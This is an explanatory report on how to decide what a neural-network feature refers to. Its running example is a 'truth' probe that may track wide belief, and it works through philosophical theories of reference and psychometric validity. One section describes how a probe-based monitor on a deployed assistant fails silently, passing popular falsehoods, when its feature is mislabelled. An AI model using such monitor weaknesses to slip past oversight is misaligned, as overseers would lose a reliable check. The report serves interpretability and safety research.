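# What a neural network feature refers to, and how its causal role across contexts can settle it

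## What does it mean to say that a feature in a neural network refers to something?

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers, and between the first layer and the last the input exists only as lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers search those numbers for patterns that correlate with something a person can name, and they have reported patterns for truth, sentiment, refusal, deception and much else. Someone who calls a pattern "the truth feature" is claiming that it stands for truth rather than some other property that true sentences tend to share, and that claim can be wrong even if every measurement behind it is correct.

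### Activations, directions and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations exist only while the model runs on a particular input, whereas its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

A feature is a direction, a group of directions (a subspace) or a single unit in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property. Researchers have turned to directions because individual neurons, each a single number in the activations, often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A direction is a fixed way of weighting these numbers and adding them up. Two sentences may differ in thousands of separate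 numbers and still differ in a regular way along one direction. The conjecture that models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A common tool for finding one is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. If h is the activation vector, the probe computes a score:

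s(h) = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bias b is a constant that shifts the zero point. In a toy model with three numbers per token, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1 give s = 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. A score above zero counts as "yes". Training adjusts w and b until the labelled examples fall on the right side of zero. Some researchers instead compute w by subtracting the average activation of the "no" examples from the average of the "yes" examples. Either way, w is a direction, and researchers name it after the labels they used.

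A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A person or another model then names each direction based on the inputs that activate it.

### Vehicle and content

Reference is a relation between activity inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what that activity represents, called its content. On a map, the vehicle is a thin blue line and the content is a river, and the two are easy to tell apart because one is ink and the other is water.

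Interpretability researchers do confuse a vehicle with what it represents, because they use the word "feature" for both. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* An influential paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which only something inside a network can be. Elsewhere the same paper describes neurons that recognise dog-related features, such as heads, which belong to the dog. A later paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things being represented, such as the colour red and a dog's snout, but in places also uses it for directions in activation space. Usage varies even among people who mean only the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to linear directions, the elements of a sparse autoencoder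 and the nodes of a circuit, all of which researchers can intervene on.

The slip matters because it merges two lines of research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about vehicles, such as which part of a model encodes the language of the input, from questions about contents, such as whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. An accurate probe partly answers the first example but leaves the second largely open.

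Careful definitions can also obscure the second question. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature for a concept c if its activity predicts when c is present and if strengthening or suppressing that activity changes the model's behaviour related to c. This working definition is sensible, and stricter than much practice because it requires causal evidence as well as prediction. But it assumes that c has already been chosen. If a second concept accompanies c throughout the data, the same structure may well satisfy the definition for both.

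Showing that a unit has only one meaning doesn't establish what that meaning is, either. Interpretability researchers call such a unit monosemantic, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria in current use, including that the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Even a perfectly coherent set of inputs can have more than one good description.

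In this report, "feature" means the vehicle of representation, and a feature's referent is the property or thing it stands for. The referent may be in the world, in the text or in the model itself.

### Truth or wide belief?

Suppose researchers want a probe for truth. They write a few hundred short statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Baghdad is in China", and label each one true or false. They run the model on every statement, record the activations at the full stop, and fit a probe. The probe classifies new statements of the same kind almost perfectly, and they call its direction the truth direction.

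Marks and Tegmark (2023) did something close to this in *The Geometry of Truth* with LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements because they wanted ones that the models could very likely recognize as true or false. They acknowledge that such statements cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as being commonly believed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also mentions commonly held beliefs among the things a truth probe might pick up. In the example, nearly everybody accepts each true statement on the list, and hardly anybody accepts the false ones.

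The labelled list is the reference set, the examples researchers use to pick out and name a feature. For a sparse autoencoder, the reference set is the inputs that someone reads before naming a unit. Truth is the target property, the one the researchers have in mind. Wide belief is a look-alike, a different property that coincides with the target in much or all of the reference set. Researchers also call a look-alike a nuisance, a confound or a spurious correlate.

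The feature might stand for truth or for being widely believed. A statement can be true or false, and widely believed or not, which gives four kinds of statement. The last three columns of the table show the scores that three different features would produce for each kind.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Tracks truth | Tracks wide belief | Tracks a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
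| Reno is west of Los Angeles | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Baghdad is in China | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference set contains only the first and last kinds of statement, and all three features are perfectly accurate on those. The two middle rows distinguish the first feature from the second, but the mixture is harder to detect. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the mixture's general form as T + αN, where T (the target) and N (the nuisance) are each 1 or 0 and α lies between 0 and 1. In the table, α is 0.5. This score ranks every true statement above every false one, so it gets a perfect result on all four kinds in a test that only checks the ranking. But it also changes by α whenever a statement's popularity changes and its truth does not, so equal accuracy cannot show that two scores measure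 the same thing.

Suppose that the feature is strongly active on the sentence about the Great Wall. It may stand for truth, in which case the model has made a mistake, as many people do, or it may stand for wide belief, in which case the model has made no mistake. The activity is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires an account of what ties a feature to one property. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), any serious theory must explain how a state can have determinate content when it stands in causal or statistical relations to many possible things.

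The evidence for any such account comes from instances. An instance is one occasion on which the feature is active, together with its causes and effects on that occasion. For example, the model reads the Tokyo sentence, the score at the full stop is high, and the model writes "TRUE" when asked for a verdict. Many instances together show the feature's causal role. The upstream side of that role is whatever makes the feature active, and the downstream side is what that activity then does in the model. We would expect a truth feature to respond to true statements, however obscure, and to affect the model's verdicts and its inferences about what else must be true. A feature for wide belief should respond to popular errors, and it might affect the model's guess at what a quiz contestant will answer.

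Researchers can intervene instead of waiting for revealing instances to turn up. An input edit is meant to change only one property of the text. Replacing "the Moon" with "Mars" in the Great Wall sentence, for example, turns a falsehood that many people believe into one that few believe. If the score drops, popularity was probably contributing to it. We can't be certain, because the edit also swaps one heavenly body for another, and edits that change exactly one property are hard to write.

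An activation edit leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The simplest kind adds a multiple of the probe's own direction, which raises the probe's score by a known amount:

s(h + kw) = s(h) + k‖w‖²

where k sets the size of the push and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Researchers might do this while the model reads "Baghdad is in China" and watch whether the verdict flips from "FALSE" to "TRUE". A flip is evidence that activity along this direction can affect the verdict. It does not yet favour truth over wide belief, because a model that leaned on popularity to reach its verdicts could flip too.

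The source of the statements also matters. An environment is a setting or data source with its own correlations between the target and its look-alikes. In a school geography quiz, true statements are widely believed and false ones are not, whereas every statement in a catalogue of popular misconceptions is widely believed but false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly includes false statements that people of an earlier era believed.

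Adding a single word can sometimes create a new environment. Marks and Tegmark discuss another property that could be mistaken for truth, the close association between two words in a sentence, such as "Beijing" and "China". In statements of the form "The city of Beijing is in China", close association correlates with truth, but inserting "not" makes it correlate with falsehood. A feature that tracks truth across both sets of statements therefore can't be tracking close association alone. Inserting "not" doesn't separate truth from wide belief, however, because everyone who accepts the original sentence also rejects its negation.

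### What a wrong label costs

Developers rely on these labels when, for example, they monitor a deployed model by running a probe on its activations and raising an alarm when the score looks bad. Suppose an assistant answers medical questions, and a monitor flags any statement with a low "truth" score, but the feature behind the score tracks only whether a statement is widely believed. The monitor's accuracy in any setting then equals the share of statements on which truth and wide belief agree. If they agree on 99 of 100 test statements, the monitor scores 99%. With no change to the model or the monitor, accuracy would fall to 70% on a subject where common opinion is wrong three times in ten, and to zero on a catalogue of popular misconceptions.

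A bigger test of the same kind would not have helped. Ten thousand more statements about cities would have raised everybody's confidence without giving any more reason to choose one candidate over the other.

This monitor also makes its errors where a truth monitor would be most useful, on statements that people cannot easily check for themselves and where common opinion is unreliable. It passes the popular falsehood and flags the surprising truth, without any sign of malfunction. Barez and colleagues call this silent failure. A monitor built on features can miss dangerous activity, with no error reported, when those features no longer track their concepts on new inputs.

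A wrong label can also mislead attempts to control a model. A developer who adds the "truth" direction to a model's activations to make the assistant more honest may make it more conventional instead. The direction itself is harmless, and if labeled correctly it might be useful, for example for finding claims in a draft that will surprise readers and need a source.

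## What could make a feature refer to one property rather than another?

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes words and thoughts refer to things, and most of them apply to features with some adjustment. On these accounts, what a state refers to depends on what causes it, on the samples people used to introduce it, on its role among other states, or on the history that shaped it. A few philosophers doubt that anything fixes reference except the purposes of whoever is describing the system. Which answer we accept determines, for example, whether a model is wrong when its "truth" feature is active on the popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

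### Causes and correlations

The simplest proposal is that a state refers to whatever causes it, but this makes error impossible. Suppose horses cause a certain state in somebody's brain, and on a dark night a cow in a distant field causes the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if the state refers to whatever causes it, it refers to horses or cows at night, so the person has made no mistake. Each unexpected cause adds another "or" to the content in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

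The same thing happens to the truth feature. It is active on "Tokyo is in Japan" and also on the sentence about the Great Wall, so on the simple theory it refers to being true or widely believed, and both responses are correct. A developer who used this theory to count the truth monitor's errors would never find any, whatever the monitor did.

A causal chain also has many links. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of seeing a dog, where reflected light and an image on the retina come between the dog and the brain activity, and each also correlates with that activity. The chain to a language model is longer. Tokyo's location affected what geographers believed, which affected what people wrote, which affected the model's weights. The feature could be about any of these.

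Philosophers have tried to repair the theory by asking for a stricter correlation. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, reviews the best-known attempt, by Fred Dretske. In its early form, a state refers to the property with which it correlated perfectly while the creature was learning. Error becomes possible later, when the creature meets something new that sets off the state without having the property. Buckner objects that real learners make mistakes during learning as well, and that real environments are too noisy for perfect correlations. A probe trained on the list of cities has a different problem, because there the correlation really is perfect, twice over:

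P(true | active) = P(widely believed | active) = 1

Dretske's later version requires only a weaker correlation, which allows for error during learning. But a state correlates weakly with many properties, so under this theory it is hard to say which one the state refers to.

Fodor's own repair, one of several that Egan mentions in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is to compare the causes with each other. Cows at night set off the horse state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still set it off. One could at least try this test on a network. For a model trained only on text, though, the test may well count in favour of a feature referring to what people believe rather than what is true. A fact reaches the training text only if somebody believed it and wrote it down, so cutting the link from belief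 to the feature would probably also cut the link from truth.

Correlations are still useful. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the success of probes as strong evidence that a model's activations carry information about the world. That seems right, and nearly every theory requires them to carry such information. But a state carries information about everything it correlates with, including properties nobody has thought to check, and some of these correlations are accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and properties grows as models get larger.

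### Samples

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that words for natural kinds, such as "tiger" and "water", get their reference from samples (Devitt and Porter, 2021, *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*). On this view, somebody points at a few animals and calls them tigers, and from then on the word refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as those animals. Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones, even if they don't know what that nature is or are badly wrong about it. Kripke imagines that tigers turn out to have three legs, and that an optical illusion made them seem to have four. The word "tiger" would still refer to them. Putnam imagines a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Our word "water" wouldn't refer to that liquid, even if nobody on either planet could tell the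 two apart.

This theory has no difficulty with error. A cow at night isn't a horse, because it lacks the nature that the sample horses share.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) adapt the theory to neural networks in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that sorts loan applicants into high risk and low risk. Its programmers train it on cases they have labelled by hand, and a scoring function rewards it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training, rather than an act of pointing, anchors the output to the property of being high risk. The suggestion fits a probe even better, since researchers train a probe only on labelled examples. The probe's "yes" would then refer to the property shared by the statements labelled "true".

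Unfortunately, the examples have several properties in common. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because pointing at a tiger doesn't by itself single it out as a tiger rather than as a mammal or an animal. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, add the example of gold. A speaker who introduces the word by its glitter hasn't excluded platinum. The statements about Tokyo and other cities share truth, wide belief and a close association between the city and the country. Contrasting them with the "no" examples rules out some properties, such as being about cities, because the false statements are about cities too, but it doesn't rule out wide belief.

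One reply is that the samples share one deep property, which explains the others. This works well for water, since being H₂O explains why the samples are transparent and liquid at room temperature. Truth is a plausible candidate for the deep property of the Tokyo statements, because the fact that Tokyo is in Japan explains why people believe it. But how people write about Tokyo explains the network's activity more directly, so belief is at least as good a candidate.

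The samples may also include mislabelled cases. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit's programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the system refers to whatever property the cases labelled "high risk" share, it now refers to being high risk or being one of A, B and C. If it refers to the property the programmer meant to mark, it still refers to high risk. Suppose a truth probe's reference set has 300 statements labelled "true", three of which are popular errors the researchers missed. Truth fits 297 of the labels and wide belief fits all 300, so if the shared property fixes the referent, three mistakes have changed it from truth to wide belief. If the researchers' intention fixes it, the probe would refer to truth even if every label came from an opinion poll. Neither result is satisfying, and on the second the network plays no part in determining what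 its feature refers to.

Cappelen and Dever choose between such versions by preferring the one that would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. The answer can then depend on where people use the system and what they use it for. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no settled answer yet.

Ordinary speakers' judgements don't settle the matter either. Devitt and Porter gave people a story about medieval biologists who described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with scales and poisonous breath. No such animal exists, but the biologists had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them. The question was whether wildebeests count as catoblepas. Devitt and Porter hoped that people's use of the word would favour Kripke and Putnam. Instead they found signs that both the description and the causal history matter, and participants contradicted each other and themselves.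 They came to doubt that one theory fits every kind term, and that experiments should rely on unfamiliar words and fantastical stories. "The truth feature" is a rather similar case, because it is a new term for something real that researchers have observed and may have misdescribed.

On a milder view, a term can refer partially to two things. Iikawa and Sasaki discuss Hartry Field's claim that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that relativity later separated. A probe trained only on cities might likewise refer partly to being true and partly to being widely believed. Iikawa and Sasaki object that this view makes some old mistakes neither true nor false, such as calling platinum "gold" before anyone could tell them apart. They prefer to let later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. The objection has less force for a feature, since nobody needs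 an untested label to have been definitely wrong all along. New samples can also narrow the reference, as a few dozen popular misconceptions labelled "false" would here.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes arguments by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch that a language model's word "Paris" refers to Paris because the model learned it from people whose use of the word traces back to the city. This kind of inherited reference helps less with features, because nobody in that chain ever used a direction in the model's activations. A related objection from Rhee is that the chain doesn't explain which internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide what the model does.

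### Roles

David Lewis started from theories instead of samples. Scientists often introduce several new terms at once by stating a theory that uses them, and in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) Lewis showed how the theory itself can define them. Write out everything the theory states about a term t, and call the result T(t). Replace t with a variable, and the theory becomes the claim that something plays the described role:

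∃P T(P)

The term t then refers to the P that makes T(P) true, whatever that turns out to be. Lewis had terms like "electron" in mind. For a feature, we can hold the direction fixed and let P be the unknown property it stands for. Someone who expects it to stand for truth might write the role like this:

1. Statements that have P make the feature active, and statements that lack P do not.
2. Of a statement and its negation, exactly one has P.
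3. "A and B" has P if and only if A has it and B has it.
4. Activity in the feature makes the model more likely to assert the statement and to draw conclusions from it.

Truth meets the conditions on negation and conjunction, at least for statements as plain as these, but wide belief meets neither. Neither "the Danube is longer than the Dnieper" nor its negation is widely believed, because most people have no opinion on the matter. For conjunction, suppose that 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and the two beliefs are independent. Then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% believe both, so a majority accepts each statement but only a minority accepts "A and B". A feature that behaved as the role requires therefore could not stand for majority opinion. This test improves on the list of cities, and it doesn't require any examples of popular misconceptions.

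Lewis's method still yields a definite answer, or at least a definite problem, when no property fits the role perfectly. Suppose the feature is active on both a statement and its negation. Then no property can satisfy the whole role, and the feature, as described, refers to nothing. Iikawa and Sasaki's example of such a failure is "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. The direction in the network still exists and may well do something useful, but the theorist has described the wrong role for it.

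In practice, a property is more likely to fit the role nearly than perfectly. The feature might behave as described, except that a few popular errors also activate it. Truth would then be a near fit, which Lewis allowed can be enough. Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids, and we still credit him with referring to oxygen. On this reading, the feature refers to truth and the model is wrong about the Great Wall, and a theory of reference should allow for such errors. However, it remains vague how close the fit must be. If truth accounts for 95% of the feature's responses and wide belief for 93%, the small difference is a weak reason for choosing truth.

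Several properties may also fit the same role. One candidate besides truth is being what a well-informed author would write. Such an author accepts exactly one of a statement and its negation, and accepts "A and B" only when accepting both A and B, at least on subjects that experts have settled. Since researchers rely on well-informed authors to label their test statements, every test statement will have both properties or neither. Lewis at first held that a term refers to nothing if several properties fit its role, and later treated its reference as indeterminate. Artificial candidates are even easier to construct, such as "true if tested before 2027 and widely believed if tested afterwards". Lewis argued in a 1984 paper that natural properties are more eligible to be referred to than gerrymandered ones. That rules out the artificial property but not the one based on a well-informed author,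 and it isn't obvious that truth is the more natural property for a network that learned from text.

Conceptual role semantics holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so the particular state that plays the role matters less. The best-known application of this view to language models is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, so no list of past stamps can define the term. What makes something a postage stamp is its relation to paying, letters and delivery. Similarly, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. Researchers therefore can't learn what a model's states mean from its training data or architecture, and have to examine how the states affect one another.

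For the truth feature, this would mean testing its relations to features for negation, evidence, certainty and assertion. That is a sensible programme, but it leaves open which facts about the world would make the feature's activity accurate, which is what someone running a monitor wants to know. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes further and treats truth and reference, for language models, as internal parts of a practice of using language, with no guaranteed tie to anything outside it.

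Some philosophers hope that the relations among a model's features can determine what those features represent. If a model's city features are arranged like the cities on a map, perhaps they represent those cities. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a correspondence isn't enough on its own, but that models trained only on text could still represent the world. One difficulty, as Egan points out, is that a set of internal states is likely to resemble many different things in structure. A pattern that matches the distances between cities might also match how often people mention the cities together.

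### What training selected for

According to teleosemantics, a state refers to what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of past selection. For example, a frog has an internal state that makes its tongue shoot out. The state persists in frogs because it was active near food often enough to get ancestral frogs fed. When a pellet triggers the state, the state fails to do what evolution selected it for, so this is a mistake even if such pellets are common.

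The theory applies to networks, with training as the selecting process. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are, and a feature tends to survive if it helps reduce that loss. So we should ask which property the feature had to track to help.

For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text, the answer isn't flattering to truth. Suppose that 100 passages discuss whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 80 of them repeat the myth. A model that follows common opinion and gives the myth a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of

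−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

A model that follows the facts and gives the myth a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.33. Wherever what people write differs from the facts, this kind of training rewards the model for tracking what people write.

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière are nevertheless optimistic. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) and its later versions, they set two conditions, which Rhee summarises: an internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet both without cameras or bodies. Their argument relies largely on later training, in which people rate a model's answers. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that raters ask the model to bring its outputs into line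 with how the world is, so its states may acquire functions that involve the world. The two philosophers also suggest that a model can acquire such functions during use, from examples in its prompt.

Two critiques from 2026 reject the inference that selection by human raters makes a model's features refer to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models have serious trouble meeting the condition on selection history. It concludes that activations and features represent co-occurrence statistics after the first stage of training, and that later training redirects them towards the human beliefs expressed in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a model's selection history derives its connection to the world from the raters. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding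 and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language.

The critiques are strongest in cases where truth and widespread belief differ. If raters believe the myth about the Great Wall, they reward the model for repeating it, and training doesn't favour truth. If they look the answer up, training begins to favour truth, or at least what reference works contain. But developers also train models against checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a proof checker accepts a proof. It may be more plausible that a feature shaped by such training refers to correctness itself. Under this theory, the answer probably differs between features in the same model.

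It also has the old problem of leaving reference indeterminate. Egan notes that defenders of teleosemantics have variously proposed that the frog's state refers to flies, to frog food and to small dark moving things. All three were present when the frog's ancestors got fed. Likewise, most of the passages that lowered a model's loss contained statements that were true, widely believed and what a well-informed author would write.

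Relying on history also has an odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined a bolt of lightning that accidentally assembles a perfect duplicate of a person out of swamp matter. The duplicate has no history, so on a strict reading of teleosemantics its states refer to nothing. Suppose a random number generator produced the exact weights of a trained language model. Every experiment on the two models would give the same results, but on the same strict reading only the trained model would have features that refer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a less strict view from Nicholas Shea, who holds that the duplicate would acquire content once it began to learn from success and failure, and that learning and design can confer functions, as evolution can. Shea also gives weight to the downstream systems that use a state, which brings his theory closer to one based on a feature's causal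 role.

Researchers can observe part of a feature's history if they keep copies of the model from different stages of training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on seven such copies of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features across the copies by how similarly they responded to the same text. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 persistent features had appeared by step 1,000 of 143,000. Removing all 51 from the finished model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing 49 features of similar breadth that had not persisted raised it by 0.57.

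Stecher and colleagues found that at step 1,000 of training, these features already responded to much the same text as they would at the end, but the directions through which they affected the model's predictions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. If content depends on use, as Shea thinks, then a feature's content could change during training while the inputs that activate it stayed the same. Stecher and colleagues didn't study reference, though. Their method shows when a feature appeared and how much the finished model relies on it, but not which property made the feature worth keeping. To learn that, one would have to train models on sets of texts that differ in how closely popular opinion matches the truth.

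Buckner looks to the learner's future corrections instead of its history. On this account, a state refers to whatever those corrections tend to make it track better. If a creature mistakes wax fruit for apples and corrects itself after a bite, its state was about apples all along. Buckner developed the account for whole animals that notice their own errors, so applying it to one direction in a network is questionable, and a model whose weights no longer change isn't correcting anything. But the account does suggest an experiment in which we continue training the model and see whether the feature's response to the Great Wall sentence fades or grows.

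### Content as a gloss

Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, responds to this indeterminacy more radically, by denying that a special relation holds between an internal state and what it is about. On this view, the real theory of a system describes the mathematical function it computes, how it computes it, and which things in its normal environment correlate with its states. Talk of content is a gloss, an informal description that scientists add because it is useful, for example for sorting the system's responses into accurate ones and mistakes. Someone explaining the frog's place in its environment may say that its state means "fly", while someone explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing", and neither has missed a fact about the frog.

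In the running example, then, "truth" could be a good gloss for explaining why a model does well in geography quizzes, while "widely asserted" could be a better one for explaining how the model's training produced the feature. Egan still requires a gloss to fit the world. A state can be interpreted as representing share prices only if it tracks them, which is extremely unlikely without a causal connection.

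A commenter on Egan's summary objected that the gloss can't be kept separate from the theory, because picking out a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets the frog. Egan replied that scientists do begin with a capacity they describe in terms of content, but that their final explanation need not mention content. She argues similarly in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's account reaches definite contents only with the help of the scientist's purposes. Shea (2019) answers that charge, and those of two other reviewers, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

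Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, support the deflationary side with an argument from neuroscience. Take two neurons whose activity depends on two properties, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Since n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y, the two neurons together reveal both X and Y, but neither neuron alone reveals either. Suppose X is whether a sentence is true and Y is whether it is widely believed. The Great Wall sentence (X = 0, Y = 1) then gives n₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = −0.5, and a researcher can recover both properties from that pair of numbers. Hacohen and Vishne describe the same arrangement in monkeys, where one group of neurons carried both the colour and the motion of dots on a screen. They conclude that the state has several contents and that only the researcher's interests can single one out. This argument works better for whole populations of neurons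 than for directions. The sum and the difference are two different directions, so someone who counts each as a separate feature can give each its own referent, although a single direction can still track a mixture of properties.

The most direct published defence of content is by Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, who accepts Egan's standards and tries to meet them. To belong to the real theory, content must make a difference to the system, and something other than the scientist's convenience must determine it. Heemskerk uses Chang and Tsao's study of face-responsive cells in monkeys, which described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Two groups of cells computed the same mathematical function, a weighted sum like a probe's score, but one responded mainly to shape and the other mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues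 that this difference in content distinguishes them. Egan could reply that the weights differ, so the functions do as well. Heemskerk answers that only the outside properties the numbers stand for explain why the weights have the values they do.

On this defence, content isn't up to the scientist because it can include only what the rest of the brain can decode. A toad may eat better when flies are around, but if its brain can recover only the presence of small black dots, its state doesn't represent flies. Researchers often recover more than the brain does. One study that Heemskerk cites found that only some of the information experimenters could read from neural activity was related to behaviour. Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they themselves could decode, and hypothesised that the brain does the same.

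The warning also applies to probes, since a probe may decode truth from activations that later layers never use that way. But counting only what later layers can decode doesn't single out truth. If those layers receive one number that rises with both truth and popularity, they can decode only the mixture.

The deflationary view changes less than it might seem to for someone who wants to monitor a model. The monitor flags the same sentences whatever anyone calls the feature, and what counts as an error depends on the developer's purpose, which is to catch false statements. The label is then a gloss, and it is wrong if it leads its users to expect the wrong behaviour.

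### What an experimenter would have to measure

Each theory points to different evidence, and for truth and wide belief the differences are concrete.

| What fixes the referent | What to measure | A result that would favour wide belief |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | How the feature responds when truth changes and popularity doesn't, and the reverse; whether one response depends on the other | Changing popularity alone moves the score, and changing truth alone doesn't |
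| Samples | Every property that separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples, and how many labels are wrong | The "yes" statements include popular errors and no obscure truths |
| Role | Responses to negation and conjunction; effects of activation edits on assertions and inferences | Two popular statements activate the feature separately but not when joined by "and" |
| Function and history | What training rewarded while the feature formed, and how the feature differs in models trained on other data | The feature weakens in models trained on texts where opinion predicts less |
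| The researcher's purpose | The error rate at the task for which someone uses the label | The label "widely believed" predicts the feature's behaviour better in that task |

These results can disagree. A feature could have formed because it helped predict popular opinion but, after further training, now drive the model's verdicts about what is true. A theorist of function and a theorist of roles might then assign it different referents. Most of the measurements need only the finished model. Williams and colleagues note that Harding has turned some of the philosophical criteria into concrete tests for interpretability researchers. Evidence about history is harder to get because it requires saved copies of the model and some control over the training data, which outside researchers seldom have for the largest commercial models.

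## How does a set of examples come to mix a property with its look-alike?

Most of these measurements need a probe, and a probe depends on the examples used to train it. Suppose a probe for the target property can classify 85% of a reference set correctly from a model's activations. Suppose also that a look-alike property can be read perfectly from the activations and matches the target in 90% of the examples. A probe for the look-alike would then predict the target with 90% accuracy, better than the probe for the target itself. Training favours the direction that best fits the labels, so it will usually produce one that combines the two properties. This can happen even if every label is correct.

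### Equal accuracy, different scores

The earlier mixture of truth and wide belief followed Klein's formula T + αN, where T is the target (truth) and N is its look-alike (wide belief). The next table compares a score for the target alone, s₁ = T, with a score for the mixture at α = 0.6, s₂ = T + 0.6N.

| T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

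Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the target scores higher than a random example without it. Both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1, but flipping N alone moves s₂ by 0.6, 60% as much as flipping T does.

In a correlated sample, the mixture s₂ can look like a better probe than s₁. If N matches T in 90% of the examples, s₂ averages 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.54 when the target is present and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 when it is absent. That gap of 1.48 is wider than the gap of 1 for s₁. Because real scores are noisy, a wider gap usually means fewer mistakes.

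A test restricted to conflict cases, where T and N differ, can distinguish the mixture from s₁ only when the scores are noisy. The mixture still ranks these cases correctly, but its margin is only 0.4, compared with 1 for s₁, so noise causes it to make more mistakes.

### Discriminant validity

Psychologists were working on this problem long before anyone probed a language model. They use the term "construct validity" for the question of whether a test measures what it is named for. The term's classic source is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) then distinguished convergent evidence, which shows that a test agrees with other measures of the same thing, from discriminant evidence, which shows that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something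 else.

Their classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. The humour part correlated at 0.48 with a comprehension test of general mental alertness, and the mental states part at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. The comparison with mental alertness left little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait, though someone who looked only at the correlations among the test's parts might have thought it a weak but genuine measure of one.

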